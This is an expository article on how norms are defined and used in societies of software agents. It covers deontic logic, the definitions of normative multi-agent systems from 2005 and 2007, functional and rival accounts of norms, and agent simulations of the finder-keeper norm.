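# Defining Norms by Their Function in Societies of Software Agents: Moral, Conventional and Legal Models

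## Software agents, norms and normative multi-agent systems

A normative multi-agent system is a group of autonomous computer programs whose behaviour depends partly on norms, which are rules about what each program must, may or must not do. Research on such systems combines computer science research on interacting programs with the study of norms in philosophy, law, sociology and logic. Boella, van der Torre and Verhagen (2006), in *Introduction to Normative Multiagent Systems*, trace interest in these systems to the question, shared by computer scientists and sociologists, of how a system can run efficiently while its members keep control of their own actions.

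### Agents and autonomy

A software agent is a program that acts on its own in some environment to meet the objectives its designers gave it. It responds to changes around it, takes the initiative in pursuing goals, and interacts with other agents. The 1995 paper *Intelligent agents* describes an agent with these properties as a kind of UNIX process, an ordinary running program.

A software agent is autonomous if it runs without direct intervention by people or other programs and has some control over its actions and internal state. This does not require consciousness or free will. When researchers write that an agent "decides" to break a rule, they mean that the agent's own program selected the action.

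An agent needs more than autonomy to cope with norms. According to *Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models* (2026), it should be able to identify the norms that apply, detect whether others comply with them, and choose whether to comply itself in light of the consequences. For most of the field's history, programmers supplied these abilities by writing out an agent's beliefs, goals and plans by hand. Many newer agents run on large language models instead, and Bădică, Bădică and colleagues (2025), in *Contemporary Agent Technology*, stress how much this changes. A classic knowledge-based program stores a new fact or rule permanently, and its developers can trace how the program uses it. A language model that receives the same rule in a prompt uses it only for that session, unless the surrounding software saves the rule and supplies it again. What the model learned in training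 is stored in billions of numerical weights, which nobody can easily read.

### Why the designer cannot control every agent

If one team writes all the agents, it can simply write them to behave. That option shrinks as outsiders gain access. Paul Davidsson and Stefan Johansson worked out by how much in AISB's *Proceedings of the Symposium on Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (2005), the papers of a meeting that Britain's main artificial intelligence society hosted. They sorted artificial societies by who can put an agent into them:

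- In a closed society, one team designs every agent and no outside agent can enter.
- In a semi-closed society, an outsider asks the operator to create an agent of a fixed type on the outsider's behalf. Davidsson's example was a prototype service whose agents searched for last-minute holiday tickets.
- In a semi-open society, outsiders bring their own agents, and a gatekeeper decides whether to admit them.
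- In an open society, anyone can join without asking. The World Wide Web was the obvious case.

Davidsson and Johansson also separated four parties with a stake in the outcome: the owner and the designer of each agent, and the owner and the designer of the environment. The file-sharing network Kazaa, a semi-open society, shows how their interests can conflict. The company that owned the network bundled advertising software with its program. Other people wrote versions without the advertising, and users ran those instead. The company, which owned the environment but not the agents, had little success in stopping them. Davidsson and Johansson conclude that as a society becomes more open, norm-following depends more on the people who own and design the agents and less on whoever runs the environment.

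An open system, in the broad sense, is any system that agents from different builders can join, with or without a gatekeeper, so nobody controls the internal workings of all of them. Such systems now matter commercially. Google created the Agent2Agent (A2A) standard, which lets agents from different companies work together. The Linux Foundation manages it, and over 150 organisations support it, according to Forkast's *a2a agent to agent protocol*, updated in July 2026. The protocol treats agents as opaque. IBM's *What is A2A protocol (Agent2Agent)?* explains that they can collaborate without revealing their internal memory or proprietary logic. This protects trade secrets, but nobody else can check what happens inside the agents, so rules for them have to apply to what they send and do.

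### Twenty agents and a server

Suppose twenty agents, each with a different owner, share one server, which they book in one-hour slots. The group has a rule that an agent must release any slot it will not use. The server's operator runs the booking software but did not write the agents and cannot inspect them.

An agent gains 3 units by keeping a spare slot, for example as insurance against a job that overruns. The other agents lose 5 units in total because their work has to wait. Each spare slot kept therefore leaves the group 2 units worse off.

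Suppose now that all twenty agents keep one spare slot each, and that the cost of each slot falls evenly on the other nineteen agents. Every agent gains 3 units from its own slot and loses 5/19 of a unit for each of the other nineteen, or 5 in total, so it ends up 2 units worse off than if everyone had released their slots. But an agent that releases its slot alone gives up 3 units and still loses the 5. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma because each agent does better by keeping its slot, whatever the others do, yet all do worse when all keep theirs. An agent that considers only its owner's gain therefore has no reason of its own to release its slot.

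### Norms, habits, regularities and barriers

Boella and colleagues take their definition of "norm" from the dictionary: "a principle of right action binding upon the members of a group". They set aside another meaning of the word, an average or a typical pattern, which causes confusion. A norm in their sense, such as the release rule, is a standard of conduct that the members of a group are able to violate.

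Norms regulate dealings between an individual and others, so a pattern that one individual forms in response to its surroundings alone is a habit, not a norm. Tina Balke and six co-authors make this distinction in the opening chapter of *Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, edited by Andrighetto, Governatori and colleagues (2013). For example, an agent that always books the server at nine because its owner's data arrive at half past eight has a habit, and no other agent has grounds for complaint if it books at ten instead.

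Uniform behaviour is not enough to establish a norm. Anagnou and Salge (2026), in *In Search of Machine Normativity*, use an example from research on animals. In dry country, all the animals may drink from a single pool because of the landscape, not because of a norm. Anagnou and Salge count a regularity as normative only if members maintain it through their reactions to one another, by rewarding conformity or penalising deviation, and if similar groups could settle on different regularities. High-frequency trading firms fail the second condition. They affect one another's profits, but competition drives all of them towards the greatest speed that technology allows, and no market settles on a slower pace.

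This account starts from behaviour that an observer can measure, which suits agents whose internal workings are unknown. Its drawback for rule designers is that a release rule the group adopted this morning, or one that all twenty agents ignore, produces no regularity and so would not count as a norm. A designer needs to be able to call the first a new norm and the second a failing one.

Norms differ, finally, from physical constraints. If the booking software took back every slot the moment it fell idle, no agent could keep an idle slot, and there would be no norm left to obey. The standard illustration compares a metro station, where a barrier stops anyone without a ticket, with a train that people can board without one at the risk of meeting an inspector. Blocking violations in advance is called regimentation, and leaving them possible but responding to them is called enforcement. The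 contrast is not sharp, since, as Balke and colleagues point out, a determined passenger can break the metro barrier too. But they argue that the concept of a norm does not make much sense where violation is impossible in any conceivable way. The computer scientists John-Jules Meyer and Roel Wieringa made a related practical complaint in 1993, that specifications of computer systems usually just ruled out illegal behaviour and so left unspecified what should happen when it occurred anyway.

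### Obligation, permission, prohibition and sanction

Deontic logic, which the philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright founded in 1951, is the formal study of what ought to be. Its basic operator is obligation. Write O(p) for "it is obligatory that p". The other two notions then follow:

- A prohibition is an obligation not to: p is forbidden when O(¬p) holds, where ¬ means "not".
- A permission is the absence of a prohibition: p is permitted when ¬O(¬p) holds.

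An agent that does not need its two o'clock slot is obliged to release it, which is the same as being prohibited from keeping it. It is permitted to book any free slot.

A programmer can treat an obligation or a prohibition as a constraint on behaviour, with a penalty for agents that breach it. Boella and colleagues doubt that this works for permissions, because permission to use a resource constrains nothing. This is one of their reasons for representing norms in a dedicated logic rather than as ordinary constraints.

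A sanction is an adverse consequence that others impose on an agent for violating a norm, such as a day's ban from booking. The logician Alan Ross Anderson tried to define obligation in terms of sanctions by proposing that p is obligatory if its falsity entails the sanction S, written O(p) = □(¬p → S), where □ means "necessarily". Critics objected that many violations go unpunished. Anderson replied that S need only mean that something bad, or a violation, has occurred. This answers the objection but makes the definition nearly circular, because an obligation is now whatever produces a violation when an agent fails to meet it. It is safer to define violation separately from sanction, since an agent that hoards a slot unnoticed has still broken the rule.

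Norms also need to be distinguished from obligations, as Boella, Pigozzi and van der Torre (2009) advise in *Normative Systems in Computer Science*. A norm is usually conditional, such as "if an agent holds a slot it will not use, it must release the slot". When the condition is met, the norm creates an obligation for a particular agent to release a particular slot. The obligation lapses once the agent does so, but the norm stays in place.

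All the norms so far have been regulative norms, which make actions obligatory, permitted or forbidden. Constitutive norms define what counts as what within an institution. On the server, one constitutive norm might make a message in a certain format, sent before the hour begins, count as a booking, and another might make a certain reply count as a release. Without these norms, the messages would only be electrical signals, and the release rule would have no bookings to regulate.

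Constitutive norms can also give an agent institutional power, the capacity to change others' obligations or status by performing a recognised act. Balke and colleagues borrow an example to show how power differs from permission. Church authorities forbid a priest to marry a couple of mixed religion unless both promise to raise their children in the faith. If the priest performs the ceremony without that promise, the priest may face a penalty, but the couple are still married. Likewise, an agent could book a slot without permission, and the booking would stand until someone with the power to cancel it did so.

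### The definitions of 2005 and 2007

Later writers most often start from two workshops' definitions of a normative multi-agent system. The first came out of the 2005 symposium in Hatfield, England, whose organisers, Boella and colleagues, define such a system as a multi-agent system combined with one or more normative systems. The agents can decide whether to follow the explicitly represented norms, and the normative systems specify how, and how far, the agents can modify them. The organisers had found an earlier definition by Andrew Jones and José Carmo unsatisfactory, partly because it gave agents no control over the set of norms.

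Balke and colleagues distinguish two readings of "explicitly represented". The strong reading requires the norms to exist in declarative form inside the agents and the system, where programs can consult them. The weak reading requires only that they appear in the specification of the system as a whole. This risks turning every design requirement into a norm, though it suits someone who only wants to check whether a finished system complies.

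The second definition followed four days of discussion at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany in March 2007. *Introduction to the special issue on normative multiagent systems* (Boella, van der Torre and Verhagen, 2008) records the consensus that a normative multi-agent system is a multi-agent system organised by "mechanisms to represent, communicate, distribute, detect, create, modify, and enforce norms", and by mechanisms for deliberating about norms and detecting when agents violate or fulfil them.

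The emphasis had moved from how to represent norms to what agents do with them. Boella and colleagues argue that norms need to be communicated because an agent can join an open system without knowing its rules. Agents also need ways to detect violations, because the underlying infrastructure cannot do all the enforcing when norms arise spontaneously among agents. They describe the change as one from a legalistic to an interactionist view. A vote at the workshop is consistent with this, as over half the participants preferred social settings such as virtual communities as the next scenarios to study, and fewer than a fifth chose electronic commerce with centralised institutions.

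Applied to the server, the 2005 definition raises the questions of whether the release rule exists in a form the agents can consult, whether an agent is free to break it, and who may amend it. The 2007 definition adds the practical questions of how a twenty-first agent would learn of the rule and who would notice a hoarded slot. However, the agents' freedom to disobey, explicit in 2005, is only implied in 2007 by the reference to violations, and the limits on changing norms are no longer mentioned.

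Anagnou and Salge argue that the definition used in this field presupposes agents whose cognitive mechanisms somebody designed, and so does not fit language-model agents. They are criticising the usual test for the emergence of a norm, which is that a behaviour spreads to a fixed share of the population (from 35 to 100 per cent, depending on the study) by a mechanism the experimenter specified. Their objection does not apply to the 2005 definition, whose authors say it assumes nothing about how an agent works inside.

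A more basic gap remains. Both definitions use the word "norm", and neither explains it.

### Three models for norms

Designers of normative multi-agent systems have mostly borrowed from human societies to define norms. Boella and colleagues advise them to relate their notion of a norm to the legal, social or moral literature, each of which suggests a model. On the moral model, a norm promotes values that the agents share, so an agent that breaks it acts against its own values. On the conventional model, a norm is a regularity that solves a coordination problem and that each agent prefers to follow as long as the others do. On the legal model, a norm is a rule issued by a recognised authority within a system that has its own procedures for applying, changing and enforcing rules.

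Balke and colleagues classify norms differently, contrasting a social paradigm, in which norms emerge from below, with a legal one, in which an authority sets them. They treat moral norms as one type among several. They also warn against treating the social and the legal as strict opposites. Driving on the left in Britain, for example, began as an informal practice that legislation later made formal.

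## Why define a norm by what it does

The designer of a normative multi-agent system has to write rules even though nobody has settled what a norm is. Some researchers therefore adopt a functional account, which defines norms by the work they do in a group and not by their origin, form or substance. The argument for it has four steps:

1. Philosophy, sociology, economics and law define norms in incompatible ways.
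2. A designer must still choose rules and the mechanisms that support them.
3. That choice depends on what the rules are to achieve.
4. So the designer's working definition of a norm should state its function.

Balke and colleagues come close to making this argument in the opening chapter of the volume edited by Andrighetto and colleagues. They think complete agreement on a definition is impossible, and that the key problem is to clarify "what norms are supposed to do" in a multi-agent system and which strategy is best suited to governing the agents. But they then set out three definitions of a normative system side by side, rather than defining a norm by what it does.

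### How far the argument holds

Villatoro's *A Taxonomy of Social Norms* collects several incompatible definitions. For the political scientist Robert Axelrod, the existence of a norm is a matter of degree, which depends on how regularly people follow a pattern of behaviour and how often others punish those they catch departing from it. The computer scientists Yoav Shoham and Moshe Tennenholtz defined a social law as a restriction on the actions available to agents. Suppose the server's operator posts the release rule, fifteen of the twenty agents ignore it, and nobody punishes them. The group has a social law by Shoham and Tennenholtz's definition, because the rule prohibits keeping an unused slot, but it has hardly any norm by Axelrod's.

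Some of the disagreement is only about words. A sociologist who studies how greetings spread and a lawyer who drafts statutes may use "norm" for different things, so both could be right. Because definitions vary, a designer has to choose one, but this doesn't mean that all the existing ones fail.

A server operator who posts no rule and lets the agents work out their own norms would still have to decide whether agents can see one another's bookings and whether they can refuse to swap slots with a hoarder. These decisions affect which norms can form.

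The operator also cannot always build the desired behaviour into the software. Balke and colleagues point out that a system can block a forbidden action but cannot make an autonomous agent perform an obligatory one. For example, the booking program can refuse a double booking, but it cannot make an agent announce at noon that it will not need its four o'clock slot, because only the agent has that information. In such cases the operator can only attach consequences to what the agent does, and must decide what those consequences will be.

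That decision depends partly on the aim. If the operator only wants agents to avoid submitting their jobs at the same instant, almost any fixed order will do, and each agent has its own reason to follow it. If the operator wants agents to release unused slots, each agent has a reason to disobey, so the operator needs a penalty or some other pressure. Two operators with the same aim might still choose differently if only one of them can easily monitor the agents.

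The argument is weakest where it moves from purpose to definition. An engineer chooses a bolt for the load it must carry, but the catalogue defines it by its diameter and thread. Similarly, a designer could define a norm as a rule that an authority has issued, and record each rule's purpose separately in the specification. The conclusion follows only with the further premise that a working definition is a tool, which its users should judge by how well it serves their task.

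In a review of the philosophical book *Explaining Norms*, published under the same title, Gaus (2014) defends something like that premise. The book tests definitions against imaginary cases and rejects any that clash with what English speakers would call a norm. Gaus doubts that ordinary usage is the right test for a concept that has to work in an explanatory model. He argues that if a definition leads to surprising hypotheses that the data then support, it is worth having even if it gets a few odd cases wrong. Gaus was defending the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's definition, which rests on preferences and expectations, but his reasoning also applies to design. It supports a modest version of the conclusion, that a functional definition can be the right one for choosing rules without being the truth about what norms are.

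A functional definition also has to specify that a norm is a standard of conduct that the members of a group are able to violate. Otherwise, anything that shortened waiting times would count as a norm, including a second server, an hourly charge or a program that ended idle bookings.

### Definitions by nature

The rival definitions start from what a norm is. Southwood and Eriksson (2011), in *Norms and Conventions*, define it as a normative principle that a group accepts. Their stock example is the principle, accepted among Oxford dons, that one must pass the port to the left. They explain acceptance using the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's description of chess players. The players share a habit of moving the queen in a certain way, but they also treat that way as a standard for everyone who plays, criticise anyone who departs from it, and regard such criticism as legitimate when it is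 aimed at themselves.

Defining a norm as an accepted principle captures the difference between a wrong and a cost, which a definition by function can miss. Suppose agents on two servers pay 4 units for every unused slot they keep. On the first server, they treat the payment as the price of a spare slot. On the second, they treat keeping a slot as a breach, report it, and refuse to deal with repeat offenders. Waiting times could be identical on both servers, but only the second group accepts a principle against hoarding.

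A different approach defines a norm as the command of an authority. Laws are the clearest case. Balke and colleagues describe them as rules that some authority makes, writes down and publishes. On this view, the release rule is in force from when the operator posts it until the operator withdraws it, whether or not it does any good. An agent therefore could not tell from the rule's purpose whether it applied at a given time.

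Axelrod's definition is one of several that treat norms as regularities in behaviour. Such a definition lets an outsider describe a norm as growing or decaying as more or fewer agents conform, whereas a purpose has no such scale. But a regularity is not enough for a norm, as the animals that drink from a single pool show. Southwood and Eriksson argue that a norm can also exist without matching behaviour. They imagine a Moldova in which people generally accept that one must not urinate in public swimming pools, disapprove of anyone who does, and feel guilty about doing it themselves. They do it anyway, and most of them don't know that it is widespread.

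Gaus thinks a good model need not cover a case of such universal error. The case is less far-fetched for software agents, since nobody can see inside them. Nineteen agents could each keep spare slots by running dummy jobs in them, and still file a complaint whenever they catch another agent doing the same.

The remaining approach represents a norm as a combination of an agent's beliefs and goals. According to Villatoro, in the version by the computer scientists Guido Boella and Leonardo Lesmo, an agent subject to a norm has the goals of not violating it and of avoiding sanctions, and believes that some other agent has the goal of sanctioning violations. This explains how a norm affects an agent's decisions in enough detail for a programmer to implement it. It is less useful to the server's operator, who cannot inspect the beliefs and goals of agents that other people built.

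Southwood and Eriksson accept that attitudes matter but deny that desires are the relevant ones. They suggest that all Australians might secretly want everyone to go naked on the beach and still accept that nobody may. Henderson (2014), in *Book Review*, discusses the same book that Gaus reviewed and doubts a similar example in it. In that example, people judge that everyone must give half their income to the poor and disapprove of those who give less, yet supposedly have no preference about what others do with their money. Henderson finds it hard to see how anyone could disapprove without caring at least a little.

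### Three senses of "function"

The word "function" is ambiguous too. It can mean the purpose a designer had in introducing a norm, the norm's actual effect on the group, or the effect that explains why the norm persists, which may be called its sustaining effect.

Suppose the operator introduces the release rule to shorten waits for all twenty agents. Released slots go to whichever agent asks first. Three agents query the server every second and get almost all of these slots, while the other seventeen wait about as long as before. The three report every unused slot that another agent keeps, so the rule stays in force. The operator hears no complaints about the rule and leaves it in place.

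The rule's purpose is to shorten waits for everyone. Its effects include extra work done for three owners and a great deal of query traffic. The benefit to the three owners is the sustaining effect, because it leads their agents to police the rule. The traffic does not explain why the rule survives. If the operator started allocating released slots by lottery, the purpose would be unchanged, but the three agents would have much less reason to keep reporting and the rule might lapse.

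Philosophers of science have worked out two of these senses in more detail, and Henderson summarises both. For Robert Cummins, a part's function is its causal contribution to some capacity of the system that contains it. This excludes some effects, such as the query traffic, which contributes nothing to the server's capacity to get work done. For Larry Wright, a function is an effect that helps to explain, through some process of selection, why the thing is there, as the sustaining effect does.

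These senses are distinct, and in particular, the good a norm does is not evidence of why it exists. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms*, even where a norm serves some social goal, that is usually not why it emerged. The good it does may explain why it persists, but many norms persist despite being inefficient or widely unpopular. The operator might have copied the release rule from an office policy on meeting rooms without considering waiting times.

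The argument for a functional definition starts from a designer's choice, so it concerns a norm's purpose. Defining norms by purpose also lets the designer describe a release rule as a failing norm when every agent ignores it, which a definition by actual effect would not allow.

A norm that emerges among the agents themselves has no designer and perhaps no purpose. Its function can only be one of its effects, and finding out which one requires evidence about the group. A functional account that covers both designed and emergent norms therefore has to specify, for each norm, whether "function" means a purpose or an effect.

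### Norms sorted by the problem they solve

Functional accounts become more useful when they distinguish one kind of work from another. The most influential attempt comes from the philosopher Ullmann-Margalit, in *The Emergence of Norms*, a book of 1977. She argued that certain norms are possible solutions to problems that lie in the structure of certain social situations, and she picked out three:

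- **Prisoner's dilemma norms** apply to situations like that of the twenty agents, so the release rule is one. Another is the code of honour that keeps soldiers from deserting their comrades in battle.
- **Coordination norms** apply where the parties need to fit their choices together. When a telephone call is cut off, one person has to call back and the other has to wait.
- **Partiality norms** apply where an arrangement favours one party over another, and they protect the arrangement. Ullmann-Margalit's main example is private property.

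Villatoro has two categories, which roughly match the first two of these. Conventional norms solve coordination problems, in which individual and collective interests agree and the choice between solutions is more or less arbitrary. Essential norms deal with collective action problems, in which an individual does better by leaving the effort to others. The distinction matters in design because, Villatoro argues, essential norms need outside rewards or punishments, while conventional norms can become established without them, although such incentives may speed up the process.

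This is hard to reconcile with Villatoro's general definition of a social norm as a shared restriction on actions that its followers enforce with sanctions. Taken literally, that definition would exclude a convention that nobody needs to enforce. No follower applies a sanction when an agent suffers automatically for ignoring a convention, as a driver on the wrong side of the road does, though Villatoro might argue that the harm itself counts as one.

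Villatoro also sets out conditions under which a collective action problem is a prisoner's dilemma. Let V be the value of the collective good to a member when everyone contributes, c the cost of contributing, and p the share of V that one member's contribution produces. The member's payoffs are:

- V − c if everyone contributes
- V(1 − p) if everyone else contributes and the member does not
- pV − c if the member alone contributes
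- 0 if nobody contributes

An agent does at least as well by withholding its contribution, whatever the others do, if V − c ≤ V(1 − p) and pV − c ≤ 0. Both conditions simplify to pV ≤ c, which means that an agent gains no more from its own contribution than it gives up. Everyone is worse off when all withhold than when all contribute only if V is also greater than c. On the server, an agent loses 3 units by releasing a slot, so c = 3. It gains 5 units if the others all release theirs, so V = 5. Its own release brings it nothing, so p = 0. Therefore pV ≤ c holds, and each agent loses V − c = 2 units when all of them hoard.

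Not every collective action problem has this structure. Villatoro draws on the sociologist Douglas Heckathorn, who studied how the problem changes with the way contributions add up. If D members out of N fail to contribute, the group obtains a share L of the full benefit, where

L = 1 − (D/N)^F

and the exponent F depends on the kind of good. Suppose ten of the twenty agents contribute. If F is 1, the group gets half the benefit. If F is 2, it gets 75 per cent, because the earliest contributions do the most. If F is 0.5, it gets only about 29 per cent, because most of the benefit arrives when nearly everyone has joined in.

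Different values of F, and of V relative to c, produce different games, which call for different norms. Some jobs need only a few contributors. If one agent has to clear the server's temporary files each night, the agents need a norm about whose turn it is. Other jobs, such as pausing all work so that the operator can install an upgrade, are worth starting only if everybody takes part, and these need a norm that gets every agent to contribute. Heckathorn's scheme also includes a game in which contributing is always in an agent's interest, so no norm is necessary, and one in which everyone is better off if nobody contributes, so a norm requiring contributions would be harmful.

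Ullmann-Margalit's title implies more than a classification, namely that norms emerge from the problems they solve. Piper (1988), in *Review of Edna Ullman-Margalit's The Emergence of Norms*, found four different claims in the book: that norms match the problems as solutions, that the problem situations are necessary for norms to arise, that norms are consequences of those situations, and that norms prevent the worst outcomes. Piper denied that norms solve the prisoner's dilemma. Two people who care only about themselves cannot escape it by promising to cooperate, because each has the same motive to break the promise. A code of honour helps only if it has already changed what they want, and then they are no longer in a prisoner's dilemma. *The Rules We Live By* likewise suggests that norms of fairness or promise-keeping "transform" such games rather than solve them.

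Piper had a similar complaint about coordination. Suppose your phone call is cut off, and you know that the other person has arthritic hands. You expect them to wait for your call, so you ring back. A fact that stood out to both of you solved the problem of who should call. The norm that you ring back came later, through repetition.

These objections count against a theory of how norms emerge, but they matter much less to a designer, whose job is to change the situation from outside. If the server's operator detects every unused slot and fines its holder 4 units, keeping one yields 3 − 4 = −1, and an agent that considers only its owner's gain will release it. The fine removes the dilemma without solving it in Piper's sense.

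Reviewers disagree about which part of the classification is strongest. Sunstein (2015), in *Where Do Norms Come From?*, found the treatment of prisoner's dilemma and coordination norms convincing but thought that partiality norms needed much more work. Piper thought it easier to see how partiality norms could emerge, because the favoured party has both a motive and the means to promote them, but complained that the book never explains how this happens.

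Partiality norms work against a threat from the disadvantaged party, which can improve its position by showing that it is ready to wreck the arrangement for both sides unless it gets a better share. A norm that protects the arrangement makes this threat wrong as well as risky. Ullmann-Margalit wrote that one might see such norms as "a sophisticated tool of coercion", which works as long as the norm appears impersonal.

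Suppose the first five agents to join the server hold a permanent right to the morning slots. The other fifteen could flood the server with requests until nobody's jobs ran, and offer to stop in return for a share of the mornings. A rule that requires all agents to respect existing rights, and bans those that flood the server, protects the first five. It also benefits all twenty by keeping the server running. Whether keeping the server running is the rule's main function or a convenient justification depends on whose interests are considered, so a functional definition needs to name the beneficiaries. Moral disapproval supports such norms among people, but it will have no effect here unless the agents' programs or their owners respond to it.

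### Coordination and accountability

Ullmann-Margalit and Villatoro both count solutions to coordination problems as norms. Southwood and Eriksson think this is a serious mistake. A convention, in their sense, is a regularity in behaviour that solves a coordination problem, and it can exist without a norm. They imagine friends who meet for lunch at Imelda's Inn every Friday at noon, each coming because the others do. These friends hate social obligations, and if any of them felt required to come, they would no longer enjoy the lunches and would stop having them. Their convention survives only because no norm requires them to come. The invented Moldovans show the reverse case, in which a norm exists without a regularity.

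Southwood and Eriksson argue from these differences in nature to a difference in function. Many norms exist where coordination is impossible because interests conflict, or unnecessary because people already get along. Some demand substantial sacrifices, and others mainly allow people to signal that they belong to a group. These look like typical norms, but they would be unusual if norms were essentially devices for coordination.

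Norms would also be badly designed for coordination. Coordination requires people to behave as others expect, but a norm can survive widespread disobedience. A norm also requires people to feel bound, and the lunches at Imelda's show that people can coordinate without feeling bound.

Southwood and Eriksson conclude that the core function of norms is to make people accountable to one another. A norm gives the members of a group a recognised right to demand certain conduct from each other. People have reason to want this because they cannot always rely on others to consider their interests. Each person gives up some authority over their own conduct, such as whether they drop litter or leave unwashed cups in the office kitchen, on condition that the others do the same. Accountability can also support a convention, because people's desires change more easily than their concern for what others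 may demand of them.

Henderson raises the most serious objection, against the 2013 book *Explaining Norms*, in which Southwood and Eriksson, joined by Geoffrey Brennan and Robert Goodin, repeat the claim. If a norm is by definition a principle whose demands a group recognises, then every norm creates recognised demands, and calling this its function is like saying that the function of automobiles is "automotive transportation". Henderson adds that helping people to coordinate and cooperate is plausibly a function of norms in both Cummins's and Wright's senses. Accountability may also be a function, but nothing so far makes it the core one.

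According to the 2013 book, a principle is a norm in a group when a significant proportion of the members have normative attitudes that correspond to it, and a significant proportion know this. The attitudes may be beliefs, expectations, or reactions such as resentment. Gaus objects that such attitudes need not involve accountability, since he disapproves of eating sushi but does not hold people who like it accountable. Together, the two reviews pose a dilemma for the book, because accountability follows trivially if the attitudes that make up a norm always include demands on others, and does not follow if disapproval is enough.

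One way to avoid this problem is to show that accountability takes more than private acceptance of a principle. *Moral Accountability and Social Norms* argues that resentment is fitting only when people can reasonably expect one another to recognise the demands in question, and that shared social norms can provide this recognition. If so, a norm makes accountability possible in a way that the same beliefs, held separately, would not, and the claim about accountability is more than a definition. This still doesn't show that accountability is the core function of norms.

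Southwood and Eriksson's own explanation of why accountability is valuable suggests that it is more a means than an end. In their account, people want it for the sake of other things, such as protection from one another's selfishness. On the server, an agent's right to complain about a hoarded slot matters because it gets slots released. If complaints rose and waiting times stayed the same, the operator would not call the rule a success.

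But a designer can easily overlook accountability. If all twenty agents happen to submit their jobs in a fixed order, each can predict what the others will do, but none is entitled to object when another submits out of turn. To create that entitlement, the operator has to provide a way to complain and a rule for which complaints an agent must answer.

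## Testing functional claims, and norms with no evident use

A claim about a norm's function is a claim about cause and effect, unless it only reports what a designer intended. One can test it by comparing groups that have the norm with otherwise identical groups that lack it. Anthropologists rarely find such groups, but a programmer can run the same society of software agents a hundred times, then change one rule and run it again. Lettieri and Pica (2025), in *From minds to law*, recommend such simulations to legal researchers too, for instance to study the effects of sanctions.

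### Agents that compete for food

Rosaria Conte and Cristiano Castelfranchi took this approach in a 1995 chapter, "Understanding the functions of norms in social groups through simulation". They wanted to know whether a norm of possession would control aggression. In *Homo Socionicus*, a survey of such models, Neumann (2008) treats theirs as one of the field's two classics.

Fifty agents move around a 10 × 10 grid, over which the program scatters 25 items of food. When an agent finishes an item, a new one appears elsewhere. An agent loses 1 unit of strength for each cell it moves. Saam and Harrer (1999) reprogrammed the model for *Simulating Norms, Social Inequality, and Functional Change in Artificial Societies*. They give each agent an initial strength of 40 and each food item a value of 20, while Neumann gives 20 for initial strength and 40 for food. Eating takes two rounds, during which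 a neighbour can attack the eater. Both agents lose 4 units of strength in an attack, and which of them gets the food depends on their relative strength.

In each run, all the agents follow the same strategy:

- **Blind** agents attack any eater unless they can get free food at a lower cost.
- **Strategic** agents do the same, but only attack eaters that are no stronger than they are.
- **Normative** agents follow a "finder-keeper" norm. An agent owns the food it finds first, and the others do not attack it while it eats that food. They may attack an agent that eats somebody else's.

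Conte and Castelfranchi measured the number of attacks, the agents' average strength at the end, and inequality, as the spread (standard deviation) of strength among the agents. Castelfranchi, Conte and Paolucci (1998) gave the following averages in *Normative Reputation and the Costs of Compliance*, from 100 matches of 2,000 rounds for each strategy:

| Strategy | Attacks per match | Average strength | Spread of strength |
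|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | 9,235 | 4,287 | 1,443 |
| Strategic | 4,634 | 4,727 | 1,775 |
| Normative | 3,018 | 5,585 | 604 |

The normative society was the most peaceful, the richest and by far the most equal. Saam and Harrer's version, in which the agents act one after another instead of simultaneously, produced the same ranking on all three measures.

The cleanest comparison is between the blind and normative societies, because normative agents follow the blind strategy with one exception added. But another exception that prevented as many attacks might have worked nearly as well. The normative society had 6,217 fewer attacks per match. At 8 units of strength per attack, that saves about 995 units per agent, roughly three-quarters of the 1,298-unit rise in average strength. The calculation is rough, since agents that fight less also spend their time differently. To find out how much of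 the rise depends on ownership, the experiment would need another society with an arbitrary restriction, such as a ban on attacking agents in every second row of the grid.

The agents also could not break the norm. Neumann calls them "normative automata" and points out that the model has no process by which an agent might adopt the norm or pass it on. So the simulation tests a restriction built into the agents.

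The benefit also does not explain why a norm would last. Castelfranchi and colleagues later mixed agents that respected the norm with an equal number of cheats that ignored it. The respectful agents learned from experience which agents cheated and stopped respecting the cheats' property, but they still ended with an average strength of 3,764, against 5,973 for the cheats. When respectful neighbours could also tell one another who cheated, the gap nearly closed, to 4,734 against 4,968. If agents copied whichever strategy produced the most strength, the norm would die out in both cases, although a society in which everyone followed it would be better off.

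### The same norm under other conditions

Conte and Castelfranchi also concluded that norms of this kind "seem to play an equalizing role". Saam and Harrer tested this by adding inheritance. From time to time, two neighbouring agents pooled their strength, divided it between two children and died. When the children received equal shares, the normative society was still the most equal. When one child received 90 per cent, the spread of strength was 7,662 in the blind society, 9,304 in the strategic one and 11,392 in the normative one. Average strength and the number of attacks hardly changed. Saam and Harrer inferred that the norm reduces inequality only in societies that are already fairly equal, and increases it in most others.

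However, their measure of inequality, the standard deviation, doubles if everyone's strength doubles, even though nobody's share has changed. Dividing each society's standard deviation by its average strength gives 1.58 for the blind agents, 1.56 for the strategic and 1.54 for the normative. By this measure, the norm did not increase inequality with inheritance, but it hardly reduced it either. Without inheritance, the norm had reduced inequality much more. In Saam and Harrer's runs, the figure was then 0.35 for the blind society and 0.05 for the normative one.

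A claim that a norm reduces inequality is incomplete without the conditions under which it does so and the measure of inequality used. If researchers choose the measure after seeing the results, they can often find one that supports the claim.

### Norms that persist without being useful

The finder-keeper norm has an obvious use. Many norms among people do not, and Balke and colleagues concede that function alone cannot explain them.

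In the classic form of functional explanation, as Neumann sets it out, a practice benefits society, people follow it for their own reasons, and some feedback restores it whenever it declines. Critics object that this does not explain how the practice began, and that it treats a society as an organism with needs, so that the mere existence of a practice seems to prove that society needs it.

Even when a custom's benefit is certain, it is hard to establish that the benefit explains why the custom persists. *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2020) describes how some Latin American groups add a handful of ash to the pot when cooking maize. The ash helps the body absorb niacin and so prevents pellagra, a disease that can kill. The cooks generally give tradition as their reason. The health benefit might still explain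 why the custom has lasted, if communities that gave it up fell ill and then resumed it or died out. Showing that this happened would take historical evidence, because the chemistry of maize establishes only the benefit.

Other norms persist although they do no good, partly because punishment can support almost any rule. In a simulation that Axelrod published in 1986, twenty players could cheat, and could punish cheats, though punishing lowered their own score. According to Neumann, a norm against cheating became firmly established in only one run out of five. When players could also punish those who had failed to punish, the norm became firmly established in every run. The players punished others to avoid punishment themselves, and that motive would support a wasteful norm equally well.

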